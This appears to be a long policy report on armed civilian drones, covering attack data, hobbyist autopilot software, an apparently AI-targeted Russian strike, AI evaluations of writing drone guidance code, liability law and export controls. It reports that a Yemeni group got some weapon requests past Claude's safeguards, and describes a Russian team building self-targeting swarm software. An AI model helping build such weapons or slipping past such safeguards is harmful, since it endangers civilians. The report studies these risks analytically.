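About half of the drones reached their targets, and defenses stopped 37 percent. Attacks with a known death toll killed an average of 0.79 people each. At least 200 of the 494 deaths came from two attacks in which the groups also fired missiles, and without those two the average is about 0.47. Roughly half of all attacks were aimed at military targets, which are better defended than a parade or a concert, so the figures may understate what a drone could do to a crowd. But the most active groups had money, territory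 and often Iranian help, which an American plotter would not have.

The evidence from criminal groups is less complete. Haugstvedt could verify 22 attacks in Mexico, mostly connected with cartels fighting each other or the police and army. Mexican officials report far more, but without the dates, places and targets Haugstvedt needed to check them. The cartel attacks show that a criminal organization can use armed drones repeatedly without a government's backing, but not that a person acting alone could do the same.

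Greenwood's *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (2026) describes a huge increase since early 2024 in the use of small, cheap drones to kill civilians in conflict areas. Greenwood has started an open database of these attacks and argues that knowledge spreads because fighters in Ukraine and Russia post videos, advice and software publicly. That spread is a reason to expect more attempts elsewhere, even though the American figures have stayed low so far.

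### Undercounting and publicity

Each American dataset deliberately excludes some cases. Benda and Doctor exclude bombings without an ideological motive, so the Pennsylvania man who terrorized his former girlfriend is not among their 110. ISD's count would also omit him, because Zoschak and Keneally exclude violence with a purely personal motive. They also exclude crimes aimed mainly at property, so their figures might omit a drone attack on an unstaffed substation, even though the power grid is among the targets that most worry security agencies.

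A dataset built from criminal charges also omits cases without a known suspect, such as the 2020 substation incident in Pennsylvania. Investigators had not identified the drone's operator when federal agencies circulated a bulletin about the incident the following year, so Paterson and Khalil's attribution of it to far-right extremists is doubtful.

Some investigations never become public. In November 2022, FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress that the bureau was investigating "several instances" of people in the United States trying to arm drones with homemade bombs. One of those investigations may have led to Kelley's arrest the following month. The others may have ended in state court, in charges that don't mention a drone, or in no charges. Benda and Doctor say that their total is almost certainly conservative.

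Publicity has the opposite effect, because a drone makes a plot more newsworthy, and reporters and officials are likely to emphasize it even when it was a minor part of the plan. The men in the UFC case allegedly collected guns, ammunition and explosives as well as drones, and planned for snipers to do much of the killing. Kelley's plan also included car bombs. Both are fairly called drone plots, but they would have been serious murder plots without drones.

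The same few cases also recur across publications. Hardee and Torphy, Paterson and Khalil, Dass, and Benda and Doctor all describe the Nashville plot. A reader who sees it in all four may mistake one case for a pattern. Hardee and Torphy had a further reason to choose vivid examples, because they were asking Congress for new powers and penalties.

Ferdaus and Philippi, both caught in FBI stings, wanted to use drones, and a court could reasonably treat each as dangerous. But FBI employees provided the explosives, which are hard to obtain legally and dangerous to make. Without the FBI, each man might have failed to carry out his attack or might have found another supplier, and the cases don't show which.

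Undercounting probably affects small incidents the most. Police could miss a drone that dropped a firework in a field, or record it as vandalism, but they and the press would almost certainly notice a drone attack that killed people at an American stadium. The finding that no such attack has occurred is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many people have planned one.

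## What hobbyist autonomy software changes

No public account describes an American attacker or plotter whose drone could choose its own target. But hobbyists can download software that does much of a pilot's work, and both Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that select targets on their own. Whether this makes an attack by a lone civilian more likely depends on whether the software is good at the tasks that stopped people before.

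### The five jobs in a self-flying machine

| Job | What the software does | Human skill it replaces | Is there a free civilian version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing | Keeps the machine level and steady | Constant, very fast corrections | Yes, and it is reliable |
| Following a route | Moves the machine between points on a map | Piloting and navigation | Yes, and it is reliable with a good satellite signal |
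| Recognizing objects | Labels what the camera picks up, such as a person or a car | Watching the screen | Yes, for everyday objects |
| Following an object | Keeps the machine moving with one object | An FPV pilot's hand-eye coordination | Yes, but quality varies |
| Choosing an object | Decides which object to follow or approach | Judgment | Only for harmless tasks, such as filming |

A quadcopter needs stabilizing software to stay in the air because no person could adjust four motors quickly enough. Even an FPV racer who steers by hand relies on it. Route-following software also does the steering. A farmer draws lines across a field on a map, and the drone flies along them taking pictures, without needing to recognize anything on the way.

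Recognition software usually learns from thousands of labeled images, and it makes more mistakes with objects, angles or light that those images didn't include. Many camera drones can both recognize a subject and follow it. A skier, for example, chooses what the drone follows by tapping their own image on a phone screen, and the drone films them down the slope.

Target selection means that software, rather than a person, chooses which object to act on, whether the machine then photographs it or strikes it. A drone that surveys a beach might approach and photograph every seal it recognizes. No widely used free program appears to offer target selection for attacks, but it can be a simple rule added to software that already recognizes and follows objects. A law against target selection in general would also affect the seal survey.

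### ArduPilot and PX4

The two best-known free autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, mainly stabilize the vehicle and keep it on its route. ArduPilot grew out of DIY Drones, an online community that Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, started in 2007. Its name comes from Arduino, a cheap circuit board popular with hobbyists. Volunteers and companies have since extended the software from model airplanes to helicopters, quadcopters, ground robots, boats and small submarines.

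PX4 began at ETH Zurich, where student Lorenz Meier and his teammates wanted a small drone to fly itself using a camera. A nonprofit foundation now hosts the project. Anyone may copy, change and use either program, and neither license forbids military use.

Surveyors, farmers, search teams and university laboratories all use these autopilots. The next generation of civilian drones will need more capable software. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 47 experts, describes drones that could spot wildfires within minutes, carry medicine to rural hospitals and inspect bridges and power lines. Such drones would have to recognize smoke or follow a power line, so civilian developers have good reasons to keep improving the same functions that worry security agencies.

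### Civilian software in Ukraine's weapons

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small quadcopters. The United States estimated that they damaged 20 aircraft, destroying 10 of them, according to HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*. Anderson publicly identified the software in footage of the attack as ArduPilot, which he had launched from his basement 18 years earlier.

ArduPilot stabilized the drones but did not pick out the bombers. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, and additional guidance software took over in some cases. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) reports that this software kept drones locked on target after Russian jamming cut off their pilots.

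PX4 is now also used in weapons. Meier co-founded Auterion, a company that builds on the software, and in 2025 it agreed to supply Ukraine with about 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. To make this commercial military product, paid engineers added the parts that the free student project lacked.

Most of the AI in these weapons only steers the last stretch of the flight, which soldiers call the "last mile", after a pilot picks the target on a screen. In tests over Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukrainian drones chose their own targets, according to Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August 2026 nobody had reported a death from those tests.

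### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone shaped like a model airplane flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that its software had then chosen what to hit there (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

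The hardware evidence is the firmest. Officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two such drones, a model called the Molniya, and the reporters photographed a small computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. The company said it sells them to "students, developers and startups". It doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers make them widely available.

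Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' account of it. They say it flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot. They also say an unencrypted module from the attack held pictures of the terrain along the route and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

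A drone without an antenna could simply be flying to fixed coordinates, which autopilots have done for decades, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out. But a preprogrammed drone could also use a Jetson computer to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so the article goes too far in arguing that such a drone would have no use for one. Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by image comparison in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of autonomous Russian weapons.

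The evidence that the software selected a target therefore comes mainly from its code. If officials have described the code accurately, the drone could recognize a propane tank and steer toward it. But the code doesn't show what the software had selected in the last seconds of the flight, and Kramer's sources say only that the tanks were the "most likely" target. The drone never reached them. It failed to get around an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

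Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. That description is fair if the code came from this attack, although people had already chosen the gas station and the deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation error.

Other evidence makes the Ukrainian account more plausible. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defense minister, described a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility and that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports, based on battlefield behavior, that another Russian drone, the V2U, has selected targets by itself. In November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules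 Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported the same civilian modules in several types of Russian weapon.

A civilian could buy this weapon's computer at retail, and Bondar traces the Molniya to "garage"-level experiments by civilian engineers and volunteers, which the Russian state later took up. But no public evidence suggests that the recognition software was a free download. Russia trained it for particular targets and had been testing it over Zaporizhzhia since May, where it could lose many drones and didn't have to avoid the police.

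### How far this carries to a lone attacker

Several terrorism researchers expect autonomy to help attackers with little training. An article in The Strategist predicts that autonomous drones will make terrorism "easier, more destructive, and harder to trace". In HSToday, Zachary Kallenborn and John Sullivan argue that an attacker could launch these drones with less personal risk, and that police could not stop them by jamming the pilot's signal.

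Lowy Institute researchers differ on how easily extremists could use drones in attacks. Paterson and Khalil say that open-source designs and AI are lowering barriers, and in *Extremists are weaponising drones and governments need to adapt fast*, they conclude that domestic extremists already have "intent, capability, and opportunity". But the institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* stresses that Ukraine's most advanced tactics require money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software, and expresses doubt that "lone wolf" attackers could copy them at scale.

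People disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. One person flying one drone by live video needs none of the software that Ukraine developed for the final approach to a target, while an attack by dozens of drones that find their own targets would need most of it. Kallenborn and Sullivan say that an operation like Ukraine's would be "quite difficult" for a group without a state behind it, and that coordinating a swarm adds cost. They also remind officials that "novel does not mean better" and advise comparing drones with an attacker's other options.

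Armies want autonomy for reasons that mostly don't apply to a lone attacker. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and pilots have become prime targets. Someone planning to attack a parade in an American town would usually face neither problem. Autonomy could still let such a person be somewhere else during the attack or send more drones than they could fly themselves. Both possibilities are good reasons for concern, but no known American case has depended on either.

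Butler and colleagues found that drone hardware is ahead of the software needed to operate it safely at scale. Software that coordinates a fleet well in simulation can fail with real aircraft, and a neural network that stayed within its limits during training may exceed them in a new situation. A delivery company has to test for and solve these problems before it can fly over a city. An attacker could ignore most of them, because an aircraft that fails half the time is still dangerous as a weapon.

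But a lone attacker also has few drones and few chances to practice. Every test flight costs money and might attract a neighbor's attention. Russia's software still flew a drone into a wall, even though Russia could learn from one failure and launch another drone the next day.

### AI models that write flight software

Paterson and Khalil think developing autonomous navigation requires coding ability, which is much easier to come by now than it was even in 2025. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at the AI company Anthropic, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving a drone's software.

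Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested in simulation whether AI models could write software that would guide a small quadcopter into a vehicle on a road. After each launch, the model got the results and could revise its code, up to 12 times. The researchers marked the vehicle in the first camera image, so the software had to follow a target that a person had already chosen.

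Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches. The rate fell to 47 percent when the car moved at road speed, and to 30 percent when the car also changed speed and there were objects beside the road. It was 8 percent when the vehicle's color blended into the background. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 succeeded on 20 percent of 540 launches.

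Kimi K3, a Chinese model, hit the parked car on 15 percent of launches and succeeded on 1.6 percent overall. Its score matters more than its rank suggests because people can download this open-weights model and run it on their own computers. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests and ban users, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy.

The models did better when the drone had to release a simulated load over a marked spot. Opus 5 hit the mark on nearly every drop, and Kimi K3 got within five meters on 83 percent of flights. With wind and a moving target, the best score fell to 28 percent. In another test, almost all the models could fly a route with a clean satellite signal, but Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 meters off course whenever the researchers interfered with the signal.

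Anthropic regards these results as a minimum, since the models had no internet access, no ready-made software to build on and no human partner. A hobbyist would have all three, and newer models have appeared since the test. But the simulated world was much simpler than a real street, and the researchers write that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware. The results show that a person no longer needs to be a guidance engineer to get a first version of such software, though not that it would work outdoors.

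Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases involving real equipment. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to adapt an open-source autopilot for a guided rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

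In the other case, a small team of freelancers in Russia was building software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed a small language model to run on board and decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return. The software could also select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a flight.

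Neither case is much like that of a lone beginner. Anthropic writes that the people involved already had access to their hardware and expertise in it. The freelancers did ordinary software work for a living and had ties to a research university. AI saved them a lot of labor, and the Yemeni group used it in place of human software engineers. But no public case yet shows an untrained person using AI to build a working self-targeting drone, and the squirrel-hunting drone was probably staged.

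In Anthropic's tests, Claude and the other models wrote the software before the flight and did not steer the drone themselves. If a general-purpose model could fly an ordinary drone from plain instructions, an attacker without coding skills would not need to write, understand or correct any code. The Russian team was trying something close to this, but with specialists doing the setup.

### Flying, targeting and the payload

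Flying stopped being the main obstacle years ago. Consumer drones hover by themselves, and the Pennsylvania man sentenced in 2020 dropped explosives from one long before AI models could write guidance software. Smugglers regularly fly contraband into prisons. Because flying is already fairly easy, better autopilot software will make it only a little easier.

Targeting is harder to judge because it depends on the attacker's plan. An attacker watching live video can pick the target, so the software doesn't have to recognize or choose one. When no person steers, the need for skill and testing still limits attackers, as the low scores on moving and camouflaged vehicles suggest, but AI is weakening this limit faster than any other. According to AIN's study, AI guidance is also cheap and can move from one type of aircraft to another, so a single good free version could reach many users.

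For most would-be bombers, getting the payload still seems to be the main obstacle. Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011 and Skyler Philippi in 2024 both depended on undercover FBI employees for their explosives. Drones and software improved in the thirteen years between the two cases, but that progress did not help Philippi get explosives. Anthropic similarly writes, from a technical perspective, that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint "for now".

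FBI stings tend to catch people who are looking for a supplier, so they are weak evidence about people who don't need one. Some people can clearly get explosives, since the Pennsylvania man had explosive devices of his own and police in Queensland found a bomb already mounted on a drone.

Restricting autopilot software would therefore do little to prevent attacks like those on record, whereas explosives law makes it harder to get explosives, which most plotters have struggled to do. Software restrictions could matter more if free software for choosing and following targets becomes reliable outdoors, because a person who obtained explosives could then do more with them, and from farther away.

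Guns are an exception in the United States, where most adults can lawfully buy one. The difficulty seems to be aiming a gun mounted on a drone. Even the lawyer for the Connecticut teenager thought the "flying gun" aimed poorly. But that was one home-built machine from 2015, and nobody appears to have published a test of how much newer software would improve its aim.

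## Who is responsible when software selects the target

A court can't convict a machine, so when software selects the person a machine injures, prosecutors and victims have to look to the owner who armed it and switched it on, and perhaps to the companies and volunteers who supplied its parts and code. Human Rights Watch has warned of gaps in accountability for AI weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In the United States, murder law narrows this gap for civilians, because a killer doesn't have to pick a particular victim to be guilty.

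### What the owner intended

In most states, a person commits murder by causing a death on purpose, or by doing something they know is practically certain to cause one. Someone who leaves a bomb in a train station fits this description even if they don't know who will walk past. So does someone who sends an armed drone to a parade and lets software select a target from among the marchers.

An owner who didn't want anybody to die can still be guilty of a reckless killing if they knew of a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it. The crime is usually manslaughter, or murder in extreme cases. An owner who never noticed the risk was at most negligent. Negligence can support a lawsuit for damages, but normally only gross negligence is a crime.

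Attempt is harder to prove because prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant intended the crime itself and took what federal courts and many states call a "substantial step" toward it. Someone who aims a gun by live video still has to decide to fire, but if software selects the target, the owner's last decision may be to switch the machine on. A launch could therefore support a charge of attempted murder even if the drone never found anybody.

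The software may also give police better evidence of intent before a launch. A program on a drone that searches for the face of the owner's former wife very nearly proves intent, while a lawful handgun found beside the drone in a garage does not.

### The spring-gun cases

Judges have dealt with unattended weapons for two centuries. In 1967, Edward and Bertha Briney responded to break-ins at her empty Iowa farmhouse by rigging a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened it, and the shot left him with a permanently shortened leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

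The majority applied a rule that landowners may not do with a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man to protect fruit jars, so they could not set a shotgun to do it. The opinion also listed criminal cases from other states. In Washington, a man whose spring gun killed an intruder in a boarded-up cabin was guilty of murder. In Virginia, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

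In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California went further. Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol in his garage after a theft, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face while Ceballos was out. A jury convicted him of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation. On appeal he argued that he could have shot the boy himself if he had been home.

The judges rejected this argument because nobody's life was in danger in an empty house. They also barred criminal defendants from using it at all, because it would make guilt depend on luck. The owner of a trap gun finds out only afterwards whether it shot a murderer or a firefighter. An owner who is present may realize that there is no need to shoot, but mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion".

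Some legislatures have banned setting the devices, even if no one gets hurt. England made it a crime in 1827 to set a spring gun with intent to cause serious injury, except to protect a house at night. The current version, in an 1861 Act, also covers any other "engine" meant to kill or seriously injure, a word broad enough to include a robot. South Carolina forbids placing a loaded trap gun "or any like device" anywhere in the state.

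California's booby-trap law is narrower because it covers only concealed or camouflaged devices. It might not apply to a robot that patrols a yard in plain view.

### A machine left on guard

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) applies the Iowa case, *Katko v. Briney*, to robots. A robot that shot everyone who crossed a fence would be a spring gun with a longer range, and its owner would probably be liable for the same reasons as the Brineys.

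The comparison becomes less exact if the robot can tell people apart. A defense lawyer could argue that the California judges objected to devices with no discretion, and that this one has some. But that argument would help only if the software could judge whether a person threatens someone's life, which is much harder than recognizing a person.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released an advertisement in which its H2-X humanoid robot fights off an intruder. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *The Robot in Unitree’s New Ad Looks Ready to Commit—and Fight—Crimes* that Unitree has not invented a robot that can distinguish a home invader with a knife from a spouse who has lost their keys. Demand for such a robot may exist anyway. Some people online hoped that a humanoid would one day guard their homes, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026), which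 also reported that the H2-X can run for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard model.

Better target recognition would not help an owner who was out, as Ceballos was, because only property would be at stake. It could matter if a family was asleep upstairs and the robot shot an armed attacker whom the parents could lawfully have shot. The parents would have a good defense to a lawsuit under the Iowa rule, but they might have none in a California criminal court unless the judges decided that a robot that reliably identifies threats is not a trap gun.

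An owner may also have wanted only to scare people. Edward Briney first aimed his shotgun at stomach height, lowered it at his wife's suggestion, and later testified that he "did not intend to injure anyone". The dissenting judge in Iowa thought the jury should have considered whether that was true. A robot's owner could offer better evidence than Briney had, such as a setting that limited the machine to warning shots. That evidence could defeat a charge that requires intent, but a prosecutor could still argue that it was reckless to let a computer control a loaded gun.

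### A machine sent to find someone

A drone sent across town to find a particular person is more like a letter bomb than a spring gun, which injures people who come to it. The drone's owner can't claim to have been defending a home.

The owner would still be criminally responsible if the software misidentified the target. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, a person who tries to kill one victim and mistakenly kills another is guilty of murdering the second, whether the mistake came from poor aim or poor software. Many states don't extend the doctrine to attempted murder, so if the wrong person survived, prosecutors might charge the owner with attempted murder of the intended victim and assault on the injured one.

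The law is less certain about owners who meant no harm to people. If the squirrel-hunting drone that DroneXL described had been real and had blinded a child, its owner would not have intended the injury, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the owner knew about the risk. The Brineys knew that their shotgun would fire at anyone who opened the door, but a person who downloads recognition software may not know how often it misidentifies things. Leaving any gun to fire by itself in a neighborhood looks reckless, but the owner would have a better argument if the software had worked for a year without a mistake and its publisher had described it as safe around people.

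If a stranger broke into a guard robot's software and changed what it fired at, the stranger would be guilty of any killing. The owner's responsibility would depend on why the robot was armed and how well it was secured. The legal rules are reasonably clear, but the facts may not be, since an owner could blame an intruder for a setting the owner had chosen. The robot's records might show who chose the setting, if nobody had erased them.

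### Suing or charging the supplier

An injured person may prefer to sue a company because an individual owner often has little money. US product liability law makes commercial sellers responsible for products that are defective in manufacture or design or lack adequate warnings. In most states, bystanders can sue as well as buyers. If a guard robot sold with a gun shot a mail carrier, the lawsuit would be a fairly ordinary case under these rules.

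The case against the manufacturer is much weaker when an owner turned an ordinary drone into a weapon. The drone did what its maker designed it to do, and courts often excuse manufacturers when a later change caused the injury. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court excused the maker of a molding machine after a factory cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. Courts in some other states consider whether the maker could have foreseen the change. Even then, the drone's maker could argue that it isn't at fault if the owner committed a crime.

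US courts have not agreed on whether software, such as a free autopilot, is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. It also treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A volunteer who improves a free autopilot is therefore not strictly liable under the directive, but a company that sells a drone containing that autopilot can be.

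Suppliers can also be liable for aiding someone else's crime. Criminal law generally requires that they knew about the crime and meant to help it succeed. The Supreme Court limited civil liability too in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack had sued social media companies because the group used their services. The Court held unanimously that offering a service to the general public, knowing that some terrorists use it, is not enough to make a company liable. An autopilot project could make the same argument, but not a programmer who adapted the software for a customer who had announced plans to commit murder.

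### Whether the gun makers' shield applies

Gun companies have extra protection under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a firearm, ammunition or a component part of either. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the act barred Mexico's lawsuit against several American gun makers, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided illegal sales to traffickers.

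If someone mounts a lawful pistol on a drone and commits murder, the Act will usually protect the pistol's maker, but it doesn't protect the drone's maker, because an ordinary drone is neither a firearm nor a part of one. A company that sold a robot with a built-in gun could argue that the whole machine is a firearm, but it would then need a federal license to manufacture firearms. The seller of a program that aims and fires a gun might argue that the program is a component part, but no court appears to have accepted that argument.

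The Act could protect gun companies less when software selects the target than when a customer pulls the trigger. It lets victims sue over a defective gun that someone used in a foreseeable way, unless a "volitional act" that was a crime caused the gun to fire. That exception plainly protects the manufacturer when a murderer pulls the trigger. If a licensed guard robot mistook a child for a burglar and fired, the child's family could argue that nobody made a volitional choice to shoot. The company would reply that the owner chose to switch the robot on, but that argument fails if switching it on was legal.

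### Published code and free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment gives some protection to people who publish software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But governments have more room to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

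A state that banned all publication of object-following code would probably lose in court, since the ban would also stop people from sharing code for filming skiers. A ban on programs written specifically to fire guns at people would have a much better chance of being upheld. Export law has separate rules for published code.

Free speech does not protect someone who publishes instructions in order to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help such killers. Federal law also makes it a crime to distribute information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to be used in a federal crime of violence, or gives it to someone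 they know plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. This law could cover code for steering a bomb, but not code for aiming an ordinary handgun.

### The robot makers' pledge

Some suppliers have adopted their own rules where the law imposes none. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or software and not to help others do so. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (Business Wire, 2022) refers to people who had publicized makeshift efforts to arm commercially available robots. The companies also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical safeguards. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and policing.

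Boston Dynamics has since lobbied for laws against armed robots, including the Massachusetts bill. But in May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robot dogs in military exercises with Cambodia, according to Kharon, a company that researches security risks. A soldier told the broadcaster that the robots could replace people "in reconnaissance and target strikes". A letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) described a Unitree robot with a rifle in joint Chinese-Cambodian exercises in 2024.

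Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. That may be true, since the television footage does not show who attached the rifles. Austin Wang told Kharon that Chinese rules on military information would prevent Unitree from disclosing what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Unitree has broken its promise not to support others in weaponizing its robots.

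For private buyers, the weak point is the promise to review customers. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree's Go2 robot dog costs $1,600. Nobody asks buyers about their plans for a product at that price. In 2022, before the pledge, Unitree told the South China Morning Post that it could not trace a robot dog that had appeared in Russia with a rocket launcher, and blamed resellers.

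The H2-X advertisement also shows a gap in the pledge's wording. The companies were concerned about people adding weapons to robots, but a humanoid can kick an intruder without an added weapon.

### Why open-source licenses allow weapons

Under ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018), developers promise not to knowingly support the weaponization of systems that run the autopilot. They may not design, test or use such weaponized systems even when they aren't representing the project, and those who do can lose access to it. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked whether the developers knew about military drones. A respondent called such use regrettable and said that the team had voted to keep the project and its core developers out of it.

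The code binds contributors, but people who download the software are subject only to its license, the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the program for any purpose and forbids people who pass it on from adding restrictions. PX4, the other main free autopilot, uses the shorter BSD license, and the project tells contributors that their code "must not impose any further constraints".

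A license that banned use in weapons would conflict with the standard definition of open source, which does not allow a license to discriminate against any field of activity. Some programmers have written licenses that forbid military use anyway. But ArduPilot would need permission from a great many past contributors to change its license, because they still own the copyright in their work. Even then, existing copies would keep the old terms, and the new terms would be unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

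ArduPilot's code also includes a file with instructions for AI assistants to "never generate code that supports weaponization", but someone working on a private copy can delete the file.

Hardware sellers have more control because they can refuse a customer. The *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, a drone parts maker, prohibits sales for weapons, military drones or systems that identify targets. The ban depends on the intended use, so a buyer who lies about it may still get the parts.

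### AI companies' terms of use

Leading AI companies prohibit weapons work more directly. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services to develop, obtain or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids designing weapons or the means of delivering them, although the company can agree to different terms with some government customers. Neither policy requires proof that the user planned a crime, so a hobbyist who asked for help with a gun-firing robot could lose their account without breaking any law.

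These are contracts, which companies usually enforce by blocking a request or closing an account. Some requests get through, as the rocket group in Yemen showed. Meta's license for its downloadable Llama models also bans weapons development, but Meta would have to find out about a violation and sue to enforce the ban.

### Statutes and the UN talks

No US statute on civilian conduct appears to mention software that selects targets. Section 363 covers drones that fly themselves, and the Massachusetts bill would cover robots that respond to sensor data, but neither addresses who picked the target. A legislature could cover self-firing guns without mentioning AI, by extending its spring-gun law to machines that move and are in plain view.

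Governments are discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, under a convention that restricts certain conventional arms. On November 21, 2026, the convention's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The members instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) emphasized how little the diplomats had agreed on.

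Even a binding treaty would apply directly only to states, which might then have to pass criminal laws that apply to private people. The same convention's protocol on mines and booby traps requires its members to punish people who violate it by deliberately killing or seriously injuring civilians, but only in connection with an armed conflict. If the experts follow that model, their text will not cover a guard robot in Iowa.

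They could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to extend its bans to private persons. Congress did so, and federal prosecutors used the resulting law against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly said that a chemical warfare law should cover an ordinary local assault.

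## Whether trade law reaches drones, parts and published code

An American who mounts a gun on a drone and keeps it at home has probably broken no export law. Export law applies when goods, software or technical knowledge go to another country, but it also covers some sharing within the United States. Giving controlled source code to a visiting engineer from Brazil counts as exporting it to Brazil, although lending the same engineer a drone for an afternoon normally does not count as an export.

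The State Department licenses exports of military goods on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's rules do not apply to items that the State Department exclusively controls, according to Part 734 of the regulations published by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies in the business of making Munitions List items must register with the State Department even if they never export. Neither department requires a private person to get a license to own a drone.

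### Range, payload and endurance

Both US lists draw on agreements among exporting countries. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and has 35 members, is meant to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, keeps a shared list of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Neither is a treaty, so each member applies the thresholds through its own licensing law.

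| List | Which drones it covers |
|---|---|
| Missile regime, Category I | Range of at least 300 km and payload of at least 500 kg |
| Missile regime, Category II | Range of at least 300 km with any payload, or a sprayer holding more than 20 liters |
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Designed to fly beyond the operator's sight, and able to stay up for an hour, or for 30 minutes if also stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
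| US Munitions List | Specially designed to incorporate a military item, among others |

Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains. They have more discretion over Category II.

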